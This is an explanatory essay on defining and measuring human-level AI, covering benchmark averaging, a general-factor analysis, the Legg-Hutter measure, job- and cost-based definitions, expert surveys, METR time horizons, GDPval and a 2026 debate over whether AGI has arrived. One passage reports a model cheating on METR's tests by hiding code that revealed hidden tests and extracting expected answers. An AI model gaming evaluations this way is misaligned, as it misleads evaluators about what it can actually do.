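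Interdependence is a good reason to distrust the arithmetic mean, but the stricter rules handle zeros badly. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. That figure depends on the number chosen. A number a thousand times larger would roughly double the result, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2.

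Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 per cent on storing memories and is otherwise unchanged. Based on the published scores, this would raise the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54. Neither 3 points nor 54 seems a plausible measure of such a modest improvement.

Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24 per cent by noting that it is closer than 58 per cent to the model's results on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because percentages from tests with different questions cannot be compared directly, and GPT-5's low combined score comes largely from a failure to store memories, which ARC-AGI-2 does not test.

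### Whether one factor explains AI scores

Psychologists had to combine scores from unlike tests long before AI researchers did. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g* or general intelligence, to account for this. If a similar factor explained most of the differences between AI systems, researchers could use it to weight the tests in a single score, and the choice of tests would matter less.

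Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looks for such a factor by treating models as people and benchmarks as mental tests. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but fewer than half of the possible scores exist. The main analysis uses the 19 models that have scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

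Krakauer rescales the scores so that each benchmark has the same mean and spread, then computes the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. Principal component analysis, a standard method, then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This common factor accounts for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for the equivalent factor in people.

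Part of the 90 per cent arises because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on how far each model lay above or below the line. The common factor still explained 77 per cent. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66 per cent. Krakauer also shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see what chance would produce. The first factor was far stronger than chance in every test, but a second factor never was.

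The fall Krakauer reports is much less certain than the factor itself. The share explained by the factor was 92 per cent among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 per cent among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to growing specialisation, as laboratories moved from building larger models to using different designs, tools and longer reasoning. But each period has only seven models. Their average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent, and when models score near the top of a test, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between them, which lowers correlations. The figure of 64 per cent for the most recent models comes from four models on four benchmarks, which is too few to test against chance.

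Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively once the common factor is removed, and concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. This doesn't follow, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the common factor. After its removal, each model's remaining scores must therefore add up to nearly zero, which produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found. The more informative result is that competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

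A strong common factor does not mean that AI is generally intelligent in the way people are. The factor may have a different cause in AI, since models learn from much the same text and laboratories tune them to the same well-known benchmarks. More importantly, correlations depend on differences between models, so they can't be used to detect a weakness that all models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for storing memories. If every model did, scores for that ability wouldn't vary, so it couldn't affect the analysis. One factor could then explain nearly all the differences between models even though none of them could learn a job.

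The common factor could be weak even among models that were each better than any person at every task, because the models could still have different specialities. This is a problem for Krakauer's argument that progress towards AGI should appear as a growing common factor and that the trend is in the other direction. The method also doesn't solve the problem of how to weight tasks. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the common factor, so the resulting score is close to a plain average.

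### An average over every computable task

The Legg-Hutter score avoids the choice of a task list by including every computable task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as follows:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent *π*, where an agent is any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. An environment *μ* responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, so it defines a task. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1.

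*K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. If agents A and B faced environments of 12, 12 and 10 bits, the third would count four times as much as each of the others, and A would average 36.7 to B's 60. If the third needed 14 bits instead, it would count a quarter as much as each of the others, and A would average 81.1 to B's 60. The measure is therefore an arithmetic mean, so strengths can make up for weaknesses, but its weights are based on the simplicity of each environment rather than a designer's judgement.

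Genewein and colleagues use the measure to argue that scores far above human level are possible. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of its observations, initially gives simpler ones more weight, updates these weights as evidence comes in, and plans its actions accordingly. A program built for one particular environment can still beat AIXI there. Because AIXI is a learning method, Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison would be between AIXI and the process that trains a language model, or between the trained model and AIXI after it had seen the same training data.

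No computer can run AIXI or calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Programs can only approximate AIXI, and the computing power that simple methods need grows very rapidly with each further gain. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Theorists often ignore the length of a program that translates one language into another, because that length is fixed. But a 20-bit translator could change the relative weight of two environments by a factor of a million or more. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language may matter in practice.

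This explains why Genewein and colleagues still define AGI and superintelligence by human performance. They do not use the measure literally, and it does not mark a human level. For a report about what happens after AI passes people, they need only two points that are clearly far apart, and they can describe these points by human performance in terms readers understand. They also allow that the measure could be restricted to tasks of present or future human interest, but then humans would again be choosing the tasks. They note that the overall score can be smooth even when performance on any particular set of tasks is uneven.

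### Whether human intelligence is general

If people both choose the tasks and set the standard, the definition of generality may be circular. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that researchers define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of general intelligence. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving about and understanding what they see, and that people overlook tasks outside that range because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

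Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player ever, yet he is far weaker than programs that are not especially hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. The example is also a reply to the claim that humans are general because they can specialise in anything, since Carlsen has specialised in chess about as successfully as anyone can and a computer still plays much better.

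Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in all computable environments. They say the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that an ability that depends on unlimited resources does not show that the brain is general. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop could search through every possible program for one that fits the data, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason.

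A better reply is that generality comes in degrees, and comparing AI with people doesn't require claiming that people are fully general. A person can learn to cook, drive, argue a case and play passable chess, while a chess program can only play chess. The person is more general on any list that includes a fair range of these tasks, even though neither is general over all computable tasks. Using a human task set is also not circular when the question is whether AI could do what people do. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could run a hospital has no reason to test it on echolocation. The objection does show, as Yampolskiy's did, that matching humans is not the same as being fully general.

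Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that general systems are bound to lose to specialised ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem, and add that a system with finite energy could devote almost none to each of infinitely many tasks. The theorem's strongest form treats all possible problems as equally likely, including those in which the past gives no clue to the future. Legg and Hutter's measure instead gives simple environments more weight, and some agents then do much better than others. The argument about energy works only if effort spent on one task is useless for the rest, but learning to read helps with thousands of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend that AI acquire generic knowledge and a model of the world, which would be pointless if tasks had nothing in common.

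Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", AI that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do tasks that humans can't. Their scale, the speed at which a system learns new tasks, is useful, but the threshold still comes from human performance, and someone has to decide which tasks are important. They criticise OpenAI's definition, which refers to economically valuable work, because testers would face an ever-growing list of tasks, but their own definition has the same problem.

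### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

Majumdar concludes from the formula for AGI that a system can be general only relative to a stated mix of tasks, a measure of performance and a budget. A "universal problem solver" would have to solve problems that no computer can solve. If one excludes those problems, the meaning of "universal" depends entirely on which tasks are permitted. The claim that AI can learn anything fails for a similar reason, because learning has to exploit regularities and some possible tasks have none.

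Legg and Hutter's distribution is not entirely arbitrary, because its weights follow from a single principle, but that principle and the programming language are still choices. Majumdar's claim therefore still holds, and anyone who calls a system general should be able to say for which mix of tasks.

Its consequences are limited, because many comparisons hold for a wide range of mixes. If an AI dominates a group of people on a family of tasks, its average score is at least as high as theirs under every mix of those tasks. Where neither side dominates, a researcher can report the range of mixes over which the result holds. For example, A beats B whenever the third task makes up less than 37.5 per cent of the mix and the other two are equally common.

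Majumdar's result that tiny changes in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict similarly applies only where the verdict depends on a sharp threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the change moves 0.1 per cent of the probability from some tasks to others, the average score can change by at most 0.001. The program that could do everything except learn a job would go from 0.9 to 0.899. This is a good reason to publish scores with any verdict.

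Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI without ever making a mistake, and that a system therefore cannot certify itself. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem rules out a perfect method for all systems, but not good evidence about a particular one. For example, a tester can estimate a system's success rate to within about 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, by testing it on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a stated distribution.

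## Measuring AI in jobs, prices and hours of human work

Combining different abilities into one average requires a weight for each, and no theory of intelligence provides those weights. The labour market might provide them, because employers pay for both cleaning and accounting in the same currency and measure both in hours. Several definitions of human-level AI therefore refer to jobs, wages or working time instead of abilities.

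### Jobs as the test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would need at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, and the share of jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. Examples on his lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than a "robot college student test", in which a robot takes university classes as people do and earns a degree.

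The employment test uses tasks from the economy rather than ones chosen by AI researchers, and employers' standards determine what counts as passing. It also reveals weaknesses that short tests miss. For example, a program that can do most desk work but cannot learn a new job would fail at most occupations within weeks. But software without a body cannot clean a hotel room, so under this test a lack of robots would count as a lack of intelligence.

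OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs constant supervision. "Most" is harder to interpret, because work can be measured in hours or in money. An economy might have 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $60,000, all working the same hours. An AI that outperforms the programmers but can't clean would cover 40 per cent of the hours and 67 per cent of the wages, so it would be an AGI only if "most" refers to wages.

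If competition from the AI then drove programmers' pay down to $20,000, programmers would earn only 40 per cent of all wages, and the same AI would no longer qualify. A definition based on economic value therefore has to use wages from a specified date, such as the year before the AI went on sale.

heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, focus less on a future AGI and more on present questions of power than the company's charter did.

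### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, using two definitions that replace "most" with "all". The first, high-level machine intelligence, requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, requires every occupation to be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

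The two definitions sound almost the same, but researchers give very different dates for them. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 date for occupations, an average of 122 years away, comes from the 352 researchers surveyed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the survey's dates and describes its sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. Researchers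 at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate all the models of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

Surprisingly, researchers expect full automation more than half a century after high-level machine intelligence. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and at least some of the researchers cannot have been answering the questions as written.

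The format of the occupation questions probably contributes to the gap. In 2023 the 774 participants who received this version first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, so they reached the main question with the hardest case in mind. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured a typical difficult task. The 2023 forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of only 10 years, compared with 69 years at the 50 per cent mark.

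Respondents may also read "task" more narrowly than the definition intends. A surgeon's job includes noticing that a plan has gone wrong, deciding whom to call and taking responsibility for the result. Someone who thinks of tasks as separate exercises with clear instructions could expect that machines will master all of them but still be unable to do the surgeon's job. If respondents read it this way, their answers are consistent, but the forecast for "every task" covers much less than all of people's work.

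AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but suggests that the different definitions and wording explain part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats wording effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. Anyone who cites the survey for the date by which experts expect human-level AI must therefore choose between 2042 and 2098.

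### What the AI may cost

Both survey definitions require machines to be cheaper than people, but many other uses of "human-level" leave price out. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, points out that people often imagine human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost arriving together, although the first could plausibly arrive years earlier.

Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and an AI does the same work, equally well and equally fast, for $300,000 an hour. The AI is human-level if cost is ignored, but no employer would replace the worker with it. Even a company that valued an hour of this work at $1 million would hire the person. Employers would pay for the AI only if no suitable person was available and willing to do the work.

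The AI's price has to halve about 13.3 times before it matches the human wage. If it halves every year, the AI reaches human cost about 13 years after it reaches human ability. If it halves every three months, the delay is a little over three years. A forecast of when AI will reach human ability could therefore be wrong by a decade about when it will reach human cost. AI Impacts notes that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, a gap that 3.3 halvings would close. But it draws no firm conclusion about the delay, because an early system might be much slower than a person as well as more expensive.

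Human cost isn't a fixed standard either. An AI that costs $20 an hour is cheaper than a worker in a country where the wage is $30, but not where it is $5. The AI can also lose its price advantage, as in the example of the programmers, if workers respond to it by accepting $15. To be useful, a figure for human cost needs to specify the place and year as well as the occupation.

### Task length as a measure of ability

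Hours are a more stable unit than wages, and a measure based on them has become one of the best-known in AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calls it the time horizon. It measures an AI's ability by how long skilled people need to do the tasks that the AI can complete.

METR first gives people with relevant skills a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. METR then runs an AI model on the same tasks, with several attempts at each, and records how often it succeeds. Models rarely fail at tasks that take people a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rates against the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

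*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success at a task that takes people time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. The 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which it is 80 per cent, which equals *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

For a model with an *h* of 8 hours and a *k* of 1, the curve gives these chances:

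| Time the task takes people | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80 per cent |
| 4 hours | 67 per cent |
| 8 hours | 50 per cent |
| 16 hours | 33 per cent |
| 32 hours | 20 per cent |

Its 80 per cent horizon is 2 hours. With a steeper curve, where *k* is 2, the 80 per cent horizon would be 4 hours and the 50 per cent horizon would still be 8 hours. In METR's first results, in 2025, the 80 per cent horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50 per cent ones. Someone who can check the work and try again may care about the 50 per cent horizon, but many employers would want reliability well above 80 per cent.

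A horizon of 8 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and the AI may finish in minutes. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do half of what an employee does in a day, because the people METR times are usually as new to the project as the AI is. When METR compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A task that takes a contractor 8 hours could take a maintainer one hour or less, so even a measure in hours depends on which people are timed.

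A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that METR's horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If the gap is 100-fold, a model with a 5-hour horizon in software would have a 3-minute horizon with a mouse and a browser. Both horizons have grown at about the same rate, which suggests that the growth rate applies more generally than any single horizon length.

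That growth has been fast. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI gave 50 per cent horizons of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2. In March METR made a correction that lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In May its public chart put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that it could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its existing tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the chart showed horizons doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year.

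A result from June 2026 shows how much the longest values can depend on scoring choices. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50 per cent horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such attempts. At 40 hours a week, those estimates range from about a day and a half of work to more than six and a half weeks.

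Counting a cheating attempt as a failure lowers the curve, and counting it as a success raises it. The effect is so large because the collection contained few very long tasks, so a handful of results decided where the curve crossed 50 per cent. No option is obviously right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could do the task, and discarding the attempt leaves a biased selection of tasks. The lowest value is the safest estimate of what the model demonstrably did under the rules, but it could seriously understate what the model would do if it couldn't cheat.

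METR has since relied less on a single number. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of judging conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the original ones. The lengths of the very long tasks are estimates, so that end of the scale relies partly on judgements of how long people would take rather than on recorded times.

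Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Laboratories can more easily train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, than on problems where success is vague or slow to appear. A time horizon based on checkable tasks therefore probably overstates how well a model handles work that requires judgement.

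*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Real work is a better guide to usefulness than a benchmark, but a less controlled measure. Staff who see a model improve may give it harder and vaguer assignments, which would hold down its success rate even as its ability rose. Naam's evidence is strong against using the chart to forecast what AI will do in offices, but weaker against the claim that models keep getting better at a fixed set of tasks.

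### An expert's tenth of a second

A time horizon measures finished tasks, but human working time can also be used to measure each step of an AI's thinking. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, calls an AI "expert-human level" if each of its forward passes produces as much useful output as a human expert does in 0.1 seconds of thought. A forward pass is one run of the network, which in a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word). One copy of such an AI running at ten tokens a second would therefore do the work of one expert.

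The definition lets Davidson convert computing power into a number of workers. He takes an outside estimate that training GPT-4 required 3 × 10²⁵ operations and assumes the training lasted four months, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. One forward pass needs about 10¹² operations, so the same chips could run 3 million passes a second, enough for 300,000 copies each producing ten tokens a second. He does not claim that GPT-4 meets the definition, but if a model did, its 300,000 copies would equal 300,000 experts. Davidson applies this reasoning to the automation of AI research.

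Davidson's definition excludes AI that gets expert results by having many weaker systems work together and think for longer than an expert would. It equates an hour of expert thought with 36,000 forward passes, or 0.1 seconds per pass. A model that writes 360,000 tokens of reasoning to solve an expert's one-hour problem fails this test, because each pass replaces only 0.01 seconds of expert thought. The model could still be human-level at human cost, since at 100 tokens a second it would finish in an hour, as the expert does, and it may cost less.

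This matters for current models, many of which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Davidson justifies the exclusion by saying that each step is below expert quality, even if the result is not. To estimate a workforce, one could instead include the slower model and divide the number of copies by ten. The exclusion is easier to justify for problems that no amount of mediocre thinking would solve, because no finite divisor would be large enough.

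The value of a forward pass also varies from task to task. If an expert needs three hours to write a 1,000-word summary and a model writes an equally good one in about 1,300 tokens, each pass is worth more than 8 seconds of expert time, over 80 times the standard. The same model could be far below the standard when it designs an experiment. Both tasks can be measured in thinking time, but judging the model as a whole still requires deciding how often each task comes up.

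### From matching experts to replacing them

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, released in 2025, tests AI on economically valuable work by having it produce actual work products. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, with 30 tasks per occupation and 1,320 in total. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and produced the human versions. Epoch AI estimates that a task takes an expert 7 hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's version with the expert's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

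Within months AI had reached parity on this test. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did at least as well as the expert in 70.9 per cent of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so the usual parity line of 50 per cent is lenient. A model that won 20 per cent of comparisons, tied 40 per cent and lost 40 per cent would score 60 per cent, even though experts beat it twice as often as it beat them. GPT-5.2 lost at most 29.1 per cent of comparisons, which is a strong result whether or not ties are counted in its favour.

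Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that GDPval had failed as an early indicator of automation, because models matched the experts but the economic effects remained muted. It attributed this to benchmarks needing clean, self-contained tasks that testers can run quickly and often, whereas real work is messy. But GPT-5.2 had been available for only about two months, and companies take longer than that to reorganise. This weakens the claim that GDPval failed, because slow adoption and a flawed benchmark would look the same in economic statistics.

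Epoch AI's own trial is better evidence, because it tested the work directly. One of its researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from the job:

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Researcher's forecast of an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | a working site with many wrong predictions and missing features | late 2027 |
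| Write an article from supplied data | readable, but worse than starting again, even after about forty comments | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | mid-2028 |

The copying takes the researcher about two hours and is the most tedious of the three tasks. It requires none of the expertise that GDPval would test, yet Claude struggled to copy and paste the text at all. The trial covered one person's job, involved little effort, and used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the failures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But they show that a model could match experts on polished products while failing at the routine steps around them.

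Epoch AI also argues, without relying on any particular model, that when AI takes over one part of a job, people spend more time on the rest. For example, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than the staff do, the staff would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The researcher therefore expects to keep the job for some years after AI can do all three tasks. People who treat a job as a single activity, and expect the job to end when AI masters that activity, will tend to predict its end too early.

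Checking the AI's work remains a human task, and it costs money. An expert paid $75 an hour, the rate Epoch AI uses to estimate the cost of GDPval, would cost $525 for a 7-hour task. An AI might instead attempt the task at negligible cost and get it right 70 per cent of the time, with the expert checking every result and redoing the failures from scratch. If checking takes one hour, the average cost is 75 + 0.3 × 525, or $232.50, a saving of more than half. If checking takes five hours, the average is $532.50, which is $7.50 more than the expert alone. The AI's success rate is the same in both cases, and the company still employs the expert.

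The choice of occupations also matters. In *GDPx*, a benchmark from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject selecting tasks by share of GDP or from official lists of occupations. They expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields where very capable systems pay off most, so they test chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight others, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 per cent. This cannot be compared directly with GDPval's 70.9 because the two benchmarks score differently, though both are presented as measuring economically valuable work. Measuring tasks in money leaves open whether to weight them by what people earn now or by what AI companies might earn in the future.

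AI can also replace people without matching their abilities. Davis, a computer scientist who has written for the OECD on comparing AI with human abilities, observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Tests of human-level ability may then be irrelevant to how useful the technology is. Email, for example, replaced much letter delivery, although no computer could have walked a postal round.

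## Whether human level has already been reached

In 2026 several people claimed that AI had already reached human level, and others firmly denied it. Most who denied it accepted the test results behind the claim. A similar dispute arose in 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people largely agreed about what that model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Differing definitions also explain most of the 2026 disagreement, but some of it is about facts that nobody has measured well.

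### The argument in Nature

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the claim earlier, comparing language models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was general-purpose even though later machines are far faster and more reliable.

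Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the definition that Chen and colleagues start from, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require both breadth, or abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within each domain. They think people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, but they set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary.

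Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the real people. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the leading models meet the first two tiers and that hardly any person meets the third.

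Much of the comment argues against stricter requirements:

| Requirement | Why Chen and colleagues reject it |
|---|---|
| Freedom from error | people have false memories and biases too |
| Mastery of every task | no individual has it |
| A human way of thinking | the brain is only one possible design |
| A body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Goals of its own | an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent |
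| Learning from few examples | a chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed a year |
| Profitability | it is a possible result of intelligence, not part of it |

Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, notices a tension here. The definition refers to what humans can do, and people use their bodies in some cognitive tasks, yet Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body is biased towards humans. They could avoid the tension by limiting their claim to tasks that a person can do through a screen and keyboard.

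The tiers are harder to defend. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember a colleague's name and learn a filing system, so a person's medal is good evidence of many other abilities. An AI can have some of these abilities without the others. In the 2025 assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Chen and colleagues object that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. We do, but we know much more about what else people who pass such tests can usually do than we know about AI systems that pass them.

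### Philosophical objections

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the definition itself. He calls it circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as tasks that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because a definition based on performance can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't distinguish it from pyrite. Finally, he regards skill at mathematics or science as a consequence of intelligence, which he says is essentially the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

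The circularity is easy to repair by listing the tasks. The charge that the definition includes imitations is more serious, because Feser thinks the way AI works shows that it only imitates. On his account, a program responds to the physical form of symbols, such as the letters of the word "love", and not to their meaning. Form and meaning usually go together in human writing, so a program can produce sensible sentences without understanding them. More data would only improve the imitation, much as stage magicians can improve a trick without performing real magic.

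Neurons also respond to physical signals rather than to meanings, so Feser needs a further reason why people understand and machines cannot. He refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls*, but people who don't share its view of the mind would need a different reason. The comparison with magic also fails for some products of thought. A magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, but a correct proof proves its theorem whoever or whatever produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. If the proof is correct, mathematicians can use it without deciding whether Astra understood it.

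Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, makes a more modest objection in the comments on Daily Nous. In principle, a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know about the source. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a shop full of convincing fakes. Maudlin concludes that an answer that is good evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person may not be good evidence when it comes from a computer built to produce such answers.

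*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in Nature, argues that the known mechanism by which language models produce text is enough to explain what they do. In Vannacci's view, establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the mechanism alone could not fully explain. This standard seems impossible to meet, since everything a machine does follows from its mechanism and its inputs. People might fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain. Bergen also points out that researchers still have no detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged.

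According to these objections, good performance doesn't prove intelligence. Feser could therefore be right about intelligence even if AI had reached human level in the sense of achieving what people achieve.

### Learning on the job and long projects

Whether current AI can learn a job is a question about performance, so tests could settle it. The chess master example doesn't answer it, because it concerns how long someone took to learn in the past. A model whose network stays fixed after training differs from the chess master, as would a player who could learn nothing new about an opponent.

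How much this weakness matters to the verdict depends on which cognitive tasks are counted. Nearly every whole job requires weeks of learning, but few exam questions or assignments that take an afternoon do, so a model could complete "almost all" of those shorter tasks without it.

Developers have found partial substitutes. OpenAI describes an experimental feature of its programming tool Codex that lets Astra keep notes when its context window, the text it can work with at one time, fills up. Astra can also search earlier parts of its work. Notes can record why a repair failed or what a client wanted, but a skill that people acquire through practice is harder to write down. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard these substitutes as hiding a missing ability, while an employer might care only whether the work improved. A fair test would place the system and several new employees in the same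 unfamiliar office for a month, then compare how much each had improved.

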